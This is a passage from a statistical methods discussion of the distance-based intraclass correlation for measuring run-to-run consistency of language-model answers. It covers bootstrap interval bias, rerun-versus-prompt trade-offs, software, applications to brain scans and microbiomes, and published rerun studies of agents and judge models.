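Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall with 10 subjects to another bias, which is in the estimate itself and does not come from resampling. It arises because the index contains a ratio. Suppose $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ is 0.5 and the true $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ is 1, but its estimate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The index is then 0.375 or 0.583, which averages 0.479 instead of the true 0.5.

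The ordinary ICC has the same bias. Atenafu, Hamid and colleagues (2012) measured it in *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*, using 5,000 simulated data sets per setting. When the true ICC was 0.5, the average estimates were as follows.

| Clusters | Normal true scores | Skewed true scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.470 | 0.442 |
| 30 | 0.491 | 0.478 |
| 50 | 0.494 | 0.486 |

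A cluster here corresponds to a prompt with its reruns. The skewed case is relevant to prompt sets with a few prompts whose answers are unlike all the others. Atenafu and colleagues offer a corrected estimator, which averaged 0.516 for normal scores and 0.483 for skewed scores with 10 clusters. Its formula assumes normally distributed numbers, so it does not apply directly to distances between texts.

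This bias is probably too small to explain most of the missing coverage. For 10 subjects and a true value of 0.5, a rough calculation from the simulation's normal model gives an average estimate of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Even if resampling doubled the bias to 0.04, an otherwise accurate interval would lose only about one percentage point of coverage, whereas the corrected interval fell 4.4 points short.

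Bootstrap intervals from few units are often too narrow, which may explain the rest. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and found that bootstrap intervals for a model's accuracy contained the true accuracy too rarely when the benchmark was small. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many interval methods on pass/fail results, continuous scores and 1-to-5 ratings. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely in almost every setting, and Arawjo advises against them with fewer than 100 items. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, reached 95% coverage on continuous scores and ratings, but its intervals became too wide as the samples grew. Both papers studied averages of scores rather than ratios of distances, but their results fit the pattern in the dbICC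 simulation.

The simulation also used far simpler data than text. Every subject had the same error variance, whereas a model may give the same answer to one prompt every time and very different answers to another. A single erratic prompt can then account for most of $\mathrm{MSD}_w$. With 10 prompts, about 35% of resamples would omit that prompt, while others would include it two or three times. Coverage for text could therefore be lower than in the table. Xu and colleagues suggest using the index for algorithms with a random component, which would include language models, but their simulations do not include such an algorithm.

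Someone with several hundred prompts could test the interval directly by treating the full set as the population, repeatedly drawing 10 or 40 prompts from it, and counting how often the interval from each sample contains the index for the full set. Arawjo tested intervals for averages in a similar way, by drawing small samples from the results of large benchmarks.

### More prompts or more reruns

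Extra reruns are easy to collect, but they cannot replace prompts. The reason is visible in a formula for the ordinary ICC that Liu, Hong and Tong (2026) give in *Beyond Point Estimates*. For an estimate $r$ from $I$ prompts with $J$ reruns each, it uses a transformed value that is approximately normal:

$$Z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+(J-1)r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(Z) \approx \frac{J}{2(J-1)(I-2)} \quad (J>2)$$

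For two reruns, the variance is $1/(I-3/2)$. As the number of reruns $J$ grows, the variance approaches $1/(2(I-2))$ rather than zero, because more reruns give more information about the same prompts but none about how much prompts in general differ from each other.

Suppose a study can afford 200 answers and the estimated ICC is 0.5. The formula gives these 95% intervals:

| Prompts | Reruns each | Interval |
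|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.35 to 0.63 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.31 to 0.68 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.25 to 0.74 |

Four reruns of 50 prompts are about as informative as two reruns of 100, which is useful if good prompts are hard to write. But more reruns cannot fully make up for having few prompts. With 10 prompts, the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.78 for four reruns and would still run from 0.27 to 0.73 for unlimited reruns. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, so the exact figures do not apply to text, but reruns also have a limited effect on the precision of the dbICC because its between-prompt distance depends on the sample of prompts.

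Comparisons between two measures follow the same pattern. Liu and colleagues calculate that distinguishing an ICC of 0.8 from one of 0.6 with 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference) requires 96 subjects with two measurements each, 64 with three or 54 with four. For language models, where the subjects are prompts and the measurements are repeated answers, this comes to 192, 192 or 216 answers per model. A third answer per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed by 32 without adding to the total number of answers, while a fourth reduces it by only 10 more and increases the total.

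### When the prompts are a fixed benchmark

All the intervals so far treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population. Sometimes we only care about the prompts themselves, for example when a company wants to know how consistently a model answers the 40 questions on its help page. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from selecting the questions, so two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

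For a fixed set of prompts, the only uncertainty is in the answers, and more reruns can bring it as close to zero as needed. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), the median width of bootstrap intervals across reasoning strategies fell from about 5 percentage points with 3 runs to 2.28 with 10 and 1.70 with 30. A researcher who resamples a fixed set of prompts will get an interval for the wrong question, usually one that is too wide.

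Resampling the reruns within each prompt instead would bias the index in the opposite direction. Two draws from $J$ reruns pick the same answer with probability $1/J$, and the distance from an answer to itself is zero. With four reruns, the average distance within a prompt therefore drops by a quarter, and a true index of 0.5 appears as about 0.63. With two reruns it appears as 0.75. Leaving out pairs that contain the same answer twice would remove this bias, as in the correction for duplicate prompts, but with only two reruns half of the resampled prompts would have no pairs left. The simulations by Xu and colleagues do not cover this case.

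Some researchers resample both prompts and reruns. Tu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data*, warn that this two-stage bootstrap inflates the ICC, especially when clusters are small, and recommend resampling only whole clusters. With 10 prompts, four reruns and a true dbICC of 0.5, the downward bias from resampling prompts partly offsets the inflation from resampling reruns, but the bootstrap values would still centre on about 0.60. RDocumentation describes an experimental R function, `boot.icc`, that uses this two-stage approach, drawing groups and then observations within them.

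The unit of resampling can also be larger than a prompt. If a prompt set contains five questions about each of 20 passages, the questions about one passage are not independent, and the researcher should resample passages rather than prompts. The interval is then based on 20 independent units, even though the study has 100 prompts.

### When most reruns are identical

At temperature 0, or with very short answers, a model may give identical answers on every rerun of every prompt. $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ is then zero in every resample, so every bootstrap value is 1 and the interval runs from 1 to 1. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same failure for accuracy. When a model answers every question correctly, the standard interval shrinks to a single point and wrongly suggests certainty.

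Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for proportions. If reruns do not vary for any of 50 prompts, the Wilson interval for the share of prompts whose reruns vary is 0% to 7.1%. If the true share were 7.1%, and reruns of each of those prompts were as far apart as answers to different prompts, the dbICC would be 0.93. The bootstrap interval excludes this value even though the data are consistent with it.

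The interval remains unreliable when only one prompt's answers vary. With 50 prompts, about 36% of resamples leave that prompt out and give an index of exactly 1, so the upper end of the interval is always 1. The lower end depends entirely on how far apart that prompt's answers are. In such cases, the share of prompts whose answers vary, reported with its own interval, is more informative than an interval for the dbICC.

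### Comparing two models

Liu and colleagues reviewed 23 brain imaging articles from 2022 to 2024 that calculated ICCs. Of the 21 that drew conclusions about a wider population, only five gave confidence or credible intervals. The review also found errors that researchers could easily repeat with language models.

One article computed 1,600 bootstrap values for each of two methods and compared the two sets with a t-test, which wrongly treats the values as independent observations. Suppose the bootstrap values for two models centre on 0.50 and 0.52, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. That standard deviation is already the standard error of each estimate. If the two estimates are independent, their difference has a standard error of 0.14, so a gap of 0.02 is well within sampling error. The t-test would nevertheless give a highly significant statistic of 5.7, and more resamples would increase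 it.

The correct way to compare two models that answered the same prompts is to resample the prompts, keeping both models' answers to each prompt together. Each resample gives an index for each model and the difference between the two. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these differences form the interval, and the models differ significantly if it excludes zero. For the dbICC, the researcher should leave out the duplicate blocks for both models.

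Two estimates can differ significantly even if their separate intervals overlap, so checking for overlap cannot replace a test of the difference. The same gap between estimates can be significant near 1 but not in the middle of the scale, because estimates near 1 are more precise. For 28 subjects with two measurements each, Liu and colleagues found that ICCs of 0.95 and 0.85 differ significantly (p = 0.04), while 0.75 and 0.65 do not (p = 0.47).

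Another article treated 1,395 brain regions as independent, although each subject contributed 155 of them. A rerun study would make the equivalent mistake if it counted answers, or pairs of answers, as its sample size. A study with 100 prompts has only 100 independent units, no matter how many pairs of answers the reruns produce.

Liu and colleagues rechecked 283 conclusions from 11 of the articles and found support for only 123 (43%). Without the raw data, they assumed that the measures being compared were uncorrelated, which makes real differences harder to detect. Some of the rejected conclusions may therefore be sound.

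### Software

Xu and colleagues provide the R package dbicc. The user must supply the full distance table, with rows grouped by prompt, because the package does not compute distances from raw data. The package squares the distances, so for embeddings the table should contain $\sqrt{1-\cos}$. *A brief guide to the dbicc package* uses 100 resamples in its example and recommends more in practice. The interval function, which Xu documents in *Bootstrap Confidence intervals for dbICC*, leaves out duplicate blocks by default.

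The function accepts a different number of measurements for each subject, but the underlying code by Xu and Reiss (2020) marks the blocks by their positions in the original table. After resampling, those positions are correct only if every subject has the same number of measurements. A researcher who has lost some reruns to timeouts would need to rewrite this step or cut the reruns to the same number for every prompt.

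Chen and Zhang include a bootstrap for the closely related dICC in their R package GUniFrac. It allows unequal numbers of replicates and uses 199 resamples by default, but it returns a standard error instead of an interval. When a sample is drawn more than once, the bootstrap treats the copies as different samples and keeps the distances between them, so its values are also too low on average. This bias matters less for a standard error, because shifting all the values by the same amount does not change their spread.

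Arawjo's Python package evalstats reports an ordinary ICC for numeric scores when the data contain repeated runs. It gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and Arawjo leaves validating its intervals for repeated runs to future work.

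## Use on brain scans and microbes, and the effect of pooling measurements

Xu and colleagues developed the dbICC for brain scans, where one measurement can contain thousands of numbers. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, a sign of activity, in many brain regions over time. When the signals of two regions rise and fall together, researchers call the regions functionally connected. The correlations between all pairs of regions form a matrix, and researchers want to know whether a second scan of the same person gives a similar matrix.

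Xu and colleagues used two brain scans, taken less than an hour apart, from each of 25 people who lay still with their eyes open. Each scan lasted about six and a half minutes and gave 197 time points for each of 333 regions. Correlating every pair of regions gives a matrix that contains 55,278 different correlations for each scan. Earlier studies had computed a separate ICC for each location or connection, while the dbICC gives one value for the whole matrix.

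Xu and colleagues computed the index with three distances: the Euclidean distance, the absolute distance (the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of two matrices) and $\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is the correlation between those entries. They also repeated the analysis on two smaller sets of regions: 41 in the default mode network, which is most active at rest, and 39 in the visual network. The brackets give 95% bootstrap intervals.

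| Distance | All 333 regions | Default mode network | Visual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.378 (0.329–0.424) | 0.488 (0.403–0.562) | 0.434 (0.362–0.508) |
| Absolute | 0.382 (0.335–0.426) | 0.493 (0.404–0.570) | 0.435 (0.354–0.515) |
| $\sqrt{1-r}$ | 0.382 (0.338–0.426) | 0.487 (0.414–0.555) | 0.451 (0.401–0.500) |

For all 333 regions, the mean squared distance between two scans of the same person was about 62% of that between scans of different people. Xu and colleagues call these reliabilities very low and cite an old rule of thumb that an ICC below about 0.70 is insufficient for most purposes. That rule comes from single numeric scores, so it is only a loose guide for a distance-based index.

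They suspected that the full matrices did worse because many pairs of regions are essentially uncorrelated and their entries are mostly noise. To test this, they shrank all the correlations towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero. The index rose only slightly at best and often fell, so small correlations may also contain real differences between people. Removing the parts of text answers that look like noise could have the same effect.

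### Why the three distances agreed

For each set of regions, the three values differ by at most 0.017. All three distances compare the same correlations entry by entry. If the differences between two matrices' thousands of entries roughly follow a bell curve, their average absolute value is always about 0.8 times their root mean square. The absolute and Euclidean distances are then nearly proportional, and the constant factor cancels in the index. The third distance is proportional to the Euclidean distance after each matrix is rescaled to the same mean and spread. This rescaling has little effect if the matrices already have similar means and spreads.

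Text distances have much less in common with one another. If a model rephrases the same advice on every rerun, the edit distance between reruns may be almost as large as the edit distance between answers to different prompts, even though the reruns' embeddings are close together. The index would then be near zero with edit distance and high with embedding distance.

The choice of distance made a large difference for bacterial DNA. *Using short-read 16S rRNA sequencing of multiple variable regions* compared replicates within a laboratory plate and across plates. It also compared stool samples with rectal swabs collected from the same infants at the same time. The gap between the two distances was even wider for the cross-plate and stool-swab comparisons than for replicates within a plate.

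| Comparison | Pairs | Bray-Curtis | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sample, same plate | 17 | 0.940 | 0.762 |
| Same sample, different plates | 8 | 0.899 | 0.597 |
| Stool and swab, same infant | 26 | 0.684 | 0.310 |

Jaccard gives lower values throughout, probably because a rare species detected in only one of two replicates counts as much as a common one. Such a species has little effect on Bray-Curtis, which uses abundances. For text, a distance based on the set of words in each answer could be similarly sensitive to incidental words.

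The study concluded that the laboratory method is reproducible but that stool and swabs are not interchangeable. The size of the drop between rows is harder to interpret because each row uses different samples. The stool and swab pairs all came from infants under six weeks old, while the replicates covered the whole first year. If very young infants have more similar gut bacteria, the between-sample distances are smaller, which lowers the index even if the two methods agree equally well. A comparison of language models would have the same problem if each model answered different prompts.

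### The Spearman-Brown formula

A common way to improve an unreliable measurement is to repeat it and take the average. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the reliability of that average. In the classical model, averaging $m$ independent measurements leaves the true-score variance $\sigma_T^2$ unchanged and divides the error variance by $m$. The reliability of the average is therefore

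$$\rho_m = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/m} = \frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the reliability of a single measurement. The formula is simpler in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio, $\rho/(1-\rho)$, which equals $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$:

$$\frac{\rho_m}{1-\rho_m} = m\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Averaging twice as many measurements doubles this ratio. The three incidents in the first section had an ICC of 0.86 for a single severity rating, so the average of two ratings has a reliability of 0.93. The gains in reliability shrink as $m$ grows. If a single measurement has a reliability of 0.5, the average of 4 has 0.80, the average of 20 has 0.95 and the average of 50 has 0.98.

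Published ICCs for averaged measurements often come from this formula rather than from a separate experiment. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated transcripts of simulated counselling sessions. On one scale, the ICC was 0.20 for a single expert and 0.79 for the average of a panel of 15, which matches the formula. But only 8 to 10 experts rated each transcript. With nine, the formula gives 0.69, which better describes the study's actual averages.

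The formula can also reveal inconsistent figures. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) gives single-run ICCs of 0.93 to 0.99 for several scores that models assigned, and ICCs over 0.999 for averages of four runs. By the formula, the ICC for an average of four runs can exceed 0.999 only if the single-run ICC exceeds 0.996, so either the two sets of figures describe different scores or at least one set is wrong.

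### The same relation with distances

For any distance, the definition of the dbICC gives

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = \frac{\mathrm{MSD}_b - \mathrm{MSD}_w}{\mathrm{MSD}_w}$$

With a Hilbert distance, the numerator depends only on how far apart the prompts' centres are. Pooling more measurements reduces the noise around each centre but leaves the centres in place, so only the denominator changes:

$$\frac{\rho_m}{1-\rho_m} \propto \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSD}_w(m)}$$

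Xu and colleagues show that this relation also holds for other distances, as long as pooling does not change $\mathrm{MSD}_b - \mathrm{MSD}_w$. Here $m$ can be any measure of how much data goes into one observation, such as the number of time points in a scan.

The within distance does not always fall in proportion to $1/m$. It falls in proportion to $1/(m-1)$ for covariance matrices estimated from $m$ independent observations, and to $m^{-8/9}$ for curves fitted by a common smoothing method. Researchers can estimate the rate by plotting the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio against the logarithm of $m$, or of $m-1$ for covariance matrices. A slope of 1 means that doubling the data doubles the ratio.

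Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated scans of 25 people, with 25 to 197 time points per scan. In some simulations the time points were independent, and in others each resembled the one before it (autocorrelation), as in real fMRI data.

| Autocorrelation | Slope, covariance matrices | Slope, correlation matrices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 1.018 |
| 0.6 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.736 | 0.687 |

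The slope for independent covariance data agrees with the theoretical value of 1 (standard error 0.010). Strong autocorrelation lowers the slope to about 0.7 and also lowers the reliability at any given scan length. The plots for the real scans were irregular below 100 time points. Above 100, they ran roughly parallel to the simulated line for an autocorrelation of 0.9.

The slope greatly affects how long a scan needs to be. Raising the whole-brain index from 0.378 to 0.70 requires multiplying the signal-to-noise ratio by 3.8, which would take a scan of about 25 minutes with a slope of 1 and about 45 minutes with a slope of 0.7. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the data, which Xu and colleagues warn against.

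They also warn that the formula assumes both scans of a person estimate the same true matrix. If the person's brain connectivity changes between scans, the change adds to $\mathrm{MSD}_w$. Longer scans cannot remove it, so the signal-to-noise ratio levels off as scans get longer.

*Mucosal immune responses and intestinal microbiome associations in wild spotted hyenas* (Veloso Soares, Jarquín-Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a dICC of only 0.095 (standard error 0.033) for the whole gut community of 37 hyenas, each sampled two or three times over its life. Age was one of the strongest influences on the gut community, so much of the difference between samples from the same animal probably reflects real change, which more precise laboratory work would not remove.

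A language model's answers may change between two rounds of reruns because the provider updates the model or the server handles different traffic. Suppose $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ is 0.2 and $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ is 0.8, as in the earlier three-prompt example, but 0.05 of $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ comes from a change between rounds. Pooling more answers within each round does not reduce that 0.05, so the index cannot rise above 0.6/0.65, or about 0.92.

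### Averaging embeddings

Xu and colleagues use bootstrapping as their example of an algorithm with a random component. There, $m$ is naturally the number of resamples, and the result becomes more stable as $m$ grows. A single answer from a language model has no equivalent setting. Making the answer longer doesn't make it a more precise measurement of the same thing. Lowering the temperature usually reduces the spread, but it can also change which answers are typical. To pool measurements, a researcher therefore has to combine several reruns.

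Embeddings are easy to average because they are vectors. If the reruns are independent, averaging $m$ embeddings per prompt divides the within-prompt squared distance by $m$, and the Spearman-Brown formula holds exactly for the Euclidean distance. In the three-prompt example, averaging five embeddings reduces $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ from 0.2 to 0.04 and $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ from 0.8 to 0.64, so the index rises from 0.75 to 0.94.

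The average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it in effect stretches each average back to length 1, with the most stretching for prompts whose answers vary most. If answers vary more for some prompts than for others, the formula is no longer exact, and the researcher should use the Euclidean distance between the unscaled averages.

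The index for averaged embeddings can be high even when users get inconsistent answers. Suppose a model recommends surgery in half of its reruns and advises against it in the rest. The average embedding of 100 reruns will be almost the same every time, but two patients who each ask once have an even chance of getting opposite advice. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* draws a similar distinction for numeric scores, treating single-run reliability as the realistic figure when a system runs only once. Averaged embeddings suit research on a model's typical answer to each prompt, such as studies of which topics get similar answers.

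### Consensus answers

Texts themselves cannot be averaged, so a pooled text has to be some kind of consensus. For short answers, this is usually a majority vote. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) collected 50 repeated judgements per question from models acting as judges and found diminishing returns from voting beyond about 20. A vote can also fail to produce a majority, for example when three numerical ratings all differ, even though those ratings could be averaged. In *Automatically Suggesting Diverse Example Sentences for L2 Japanese Learners* (2025), GPT-4 rated the same material three times, and the vote sometimes gave no clear rating.

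Voting also breaks the condition behind the distance form of the formula. If a model says yes in 60% of reruns, a vote of five says yes 68% of the time, so the centre for that prompt moves. If half of the prompts lean towards yes and the other half lean equally strongly towards no, the index for yes/no answers is as follows.

| Answers on the favoured side | Single answer | Mean of five | Vote of five |
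|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Voting improves reliability more than averaging when the model has a strong preference and less when it has a weak one. If the model is evenly split on a question, voting does not help, because two majority votes, each over an odd number of answers, still agree only half the time.

For longer answers, a researcher could select the rerun with the smallest total distance to the others. This is at least a text the model produced, but when the reruns fall into two equally common groups, the selected answer can still switch between them. A model could instead merge the reruns into one answer, but merging adds its own randomness and may give every answer the same style, which would bring answers to different prompts closer together.

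There is no general formula for the reliability of such consensus answers, but researchers can measure it. With 40 reruns per prompt, they can form consensus answers from separate groups of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 reruns, then compute $\mathrm{MSD}_w$ and $\mathrm{MSD}_b$ for each group size. If the difference between the two stays constant across group sizes, the slope of the log-log plot is the rate at which pooling reduces the noise. If the difference changes, the consensus method is also shifting the typical answers, and the slope reflects both effects.

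## Rerun studies with numeric scores: the choice of prompts moves the index

Several studies have rerun language models on the same prompts and computed the ordinary ICC of the resulting scores. Since the ICC and the dbICC are the same ratio, these studies show how the index behaves with real models, even though their data are grades and ratings instead of texts.

### Right and wrong answers over 64 runs

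*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposed reporting the ICC alongside accuracy for AI agents, which are models that use tools and work in several steps. The study used two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has 165 short-answer questions at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents. Most models answered each question 64 times, and another model marked each answer right or wrong.

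The table gives the GAIA results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The last column is calculated here from the study's figures. For marks of 0 and 1, the chance that two runs of a question get different marks is twice the within-question variance, which equals the between-question variance times (1 − ICC)/ICC.

| Level | Model | Accuracy | Between-question variance | ICC | Two runs marked differently |
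|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.561 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.629 | 19% |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the Level 3 ICCs, 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate. The last column suggests the opposite. Two GPT-4o answers to the same question got the same mark more often than two GPT-5 answers did, mainly because GPT-4o was nearly always wrong. (Its wrong answers may have differed from each other, but the marks don't record that.) GPT-4o has the smaller within-prompt distance, 0.09 against 0.19. But its between-prompt distance is only 0.13, against 0.51 for GPT-5, because almost every question got the same mark, so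 its ICC is lower.

The ICC compares two models more fairly when they have the same accuracy on the same questions. An accuracy of $p$ fixes the total variance of right/wrong marks at about $p(1-p)$, so the two ICCs have the same denominator. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two agents with 73% accuracy and ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. Two runs of the same question would get different marks about 13% of the time for the first agent and 28% for the second, so the first is more consistent.

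On a sample of 50 FRAMES questions, GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy of eight models (77%) and the lowest ICC (0.496). GPT-4o with search had an ICC of 0.735. GPT-5's marks varied more between runs than GPT-4o's, and its between-question variance was half as large. With GPT-4o's between-question variance, GPT-5's ICC would have been 0.66, so most of the gap comes from the difference in between-question variance rather than from inconsistency between runs.

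### How many runs and how many questions

Mustahsan and colleagues found that the ICC settled after 8 to 16 runs on Levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on Level 3. With fewer runs, it was too high. For GPT-5 on Level 3, it was 0.686 with 2 runs, 0.658 with 4, 0.636 with 8 and 0.629 with 64.

Most of this drift arises because their formula omits the correction for rerun noise used in the severity example in the first section. If we work backwards from the 64-run figures, omitting the correction would give ICCs of 0.69, 0.66 and 0.64 for 2, 4 and 8 runs, very close to the reported values. The dbICC does not need this correction, so the figure of 32 runs does not apply to text studies. More reruns still make the estimate more precise, within the limits described in the section on simulations.

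Their advice on questions and runs concerns the accuracy estimate. With $I$ questions and $J$ runs of each, its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{IJ}$$

For a fixed total of $IJ$ answers, the second term is constant, so using as many questions as possible minimizes the standard error. If the between-question variance is five times the within-question variance, 100 questions with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each. The standard error would be lowest with one run per question, but a study of consistency needs at least two.

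### High reliability with few exact matches

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models grade 996 students' short answers to science questions, three times each. In each run, a model gave five marks from 0 to 4, and the score was their average.

| Model | ICC(3,1) | Same score in two runs | Mean difference between runs |
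|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.935 | 36.1% | 0.242 |
| Qianwen | 0.945 | 41.0% | 0.211 |
| DeepSeek | 0.977 | 72.2% | 0.099 |

An ICC of 0.935 would normally count as excellent, yet two GPT runs gave a student the same score only about a third of the time. Exact matches are hard to get on such a fine scale, where changing a single mark by one point moves the average by 0.2. The ICC is still high because the students' answers varied widely in quality. GPT's average score was 3.18 for correct answers and 0.86 for answers unrelated to science, and the typical difference between runs, 0.24, is small relative to that gap.

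Whether such differences matter depends on how a teacher uses the scores. They would rarely change a ranking of the whole class. But Zhao and Li also classify answers as correct if they score at least 3.0, and a difference of 0.24 can change the result for a student near that threshold. Exact agreement is not a good substitute for the ICC either, because rounding the scores to whole numbers would probably raise agreement without any change in the model.

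The ICC can also hide inconsistency that affects only some prompts. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) computed the same ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 87 professional tasks with five runs each. The ratio was 0.78, with a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, but on 25% of the tasks the result changed between fail, partial credit and pass. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. The standard deviation across runs was 0.007 for the median task and 0.350 for the tasks whose result changed. When Sediqin and colleagues ran 50 of the tasks five more times, 46% changed result, so five runs give only a rough estimate of the share of tasks whose result changes.

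### Judge models

*The Coin Flip Judge?* had two OpenAI models score the same answers from 1 to 10, fifty times each. The ICC was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini, and about 45% of the variance in the scores came from reruns. Even so, a single score typically deviated from its average by only 0.6 points.

The ICCs are low partly because the study deliberately used pairs of answers that were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. If the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points and the rerun noise stayed the same, the ICC would be about 0.92. The noise might change, though, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary.

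*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* gives a clearer case. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18 counselling transcripts three times, and the ICC of its scores was 0.86 for how well the counsellor encouraged the client to talk about change, but only 0.33 for how well the counsellor responded to the client's arguments against changing. The published means and standard deviations imply a run-to-run variance of roughly 0.06 for both skills, so Claude was about equally consistent on both, but the transcripts differed far less on the second. The simulated clients rarely resisted change, so the counsellors had few such arguments to respond to.

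### The main objection

Like the ICC of the severity ratings in the first section, the dbICC can change when the model stays the same, which an index of a model's consistency should not do. Suppose a company tests its support assistant on 50 questions about unrelated subjects. The mean squared distance is 0.2 between reruns and 1.0 between answers to different questions, so the index is 0.80. It then tests the same assistant on 50 questions about resetting a password. Reruns are still 0.2 apart, but answers to different questions are now only 0.25 apart, so the index is 0.20. By the cut-offs that Mustahsan and colleagues use, the assistant's reliability has fallen from good (at least 0.75) to poor (below 0.50).

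Making the assistant more consistent would not close the gap. If the company halved the distance between reruns to 0.1, the between-prompt distance would also fall, to 0.15, because it includes rerun noise. The index on the password questions would rise only to 0.33, far below the 0.80 that the less consistent assistant gets on varied questions.

The mix of prompts can change the ICC even when the prompts themselves stay the same. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. On either task, two runs get different results 32% of the time. In their example, the harder task makes up 75% of cases and the ICC is 0.30. The ICC would be 0.36 if the two tasks were equally common and 0.10 if the harder task made up 95% of cases.

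Jhen-Ke Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found the same effect when comparing different judges rather than reruns. Six models graded answers to 24 exam questions. The ICC was 0.466 for the six questions without a published rubric and 0.94 to 0.98 for the others. The average gap between the highest and lowest grade for the same answer was similar, at 0.080 of full marks on the questions without a rubric and 0.085 to 0.092 on those with detailed rubrics. The ICC was lower because the spread of the answers' scores was about five times smaller on the questions without a rubric.

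Researchers can also raise the index by adding items that are easy to tell apart. Lin had the judges grade blank answer sheets as a check but left those grades out of the ICC for this reason. If the real answers to the questions without a rubric scored around 0.85, adding one blank sheet per question would raise the ICC from 0.47 to about 0.98. In a text study, adding a few prompts on subjects far from the rest would have a similar, if smaller, effect. In brain imaging, *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* likewise notes that selecting participants with larger age differences can improve the ICC.

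The index also depends on which property of the answers is measured. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas but only 4% of the variance in their number. With differences between models removed, these results imply an average ICC of about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas, although both were measured on essentially the same outputs.

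### What the denominator is for

The usual reply is that reliability is supposed to depend on the population. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* defines it as the ability of an instrument "to distinguish between patients or objects in a given population". A thermometer with an error of half a degree can separate people with a high fever from healthy people, but it cannot rank the healthy people by temperature. On this view, the index correctly shows that the assistant's answers identify the question well when the questions are varied and badly when they are all about passwords.

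This is a good defence when the aim is to tell items apart. That is the aim when someone uses a judge model to rank essays, or when a researcher wants to know, as Haase and colleagues did, whether changing a prompt makes more difference than rerunning it.

People who ask whether a model is consistent usually want to know whether its answers to the same question agree. A patient who asks twice about the dose of a medicine, for example, wants the two answers to match. How far those answers are from the model's answers about rashes or insurance doesn't matter to the patient, but it can move the index from 0.80 to 0.20. The within-prompt distance measures agreement directly.

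Embedding distances, like cosine similarities, are hard to interpret on their own. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* recommends judging measurement error against what the user can accept. When users are unfamiliar with the quantity, as with a new psychological test, it also recommends comparing the error with the variation in the population. Embedding distances are similarly unfamiliar, so a scale that changes with the prompts may be better than no scale at all.

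The between-prompt distance also reveals generic answers. Suppose one model gives nearly the same cautious paragraph whatever the question, with a within-prompt distance of 0.05 and a between-prompt distance of 0.10. Another model's distances are 0.20 and 0.80. The first model would look more consistent on within-prompt distance alone, but its index is 0.50, compared with 0.75 for the second.

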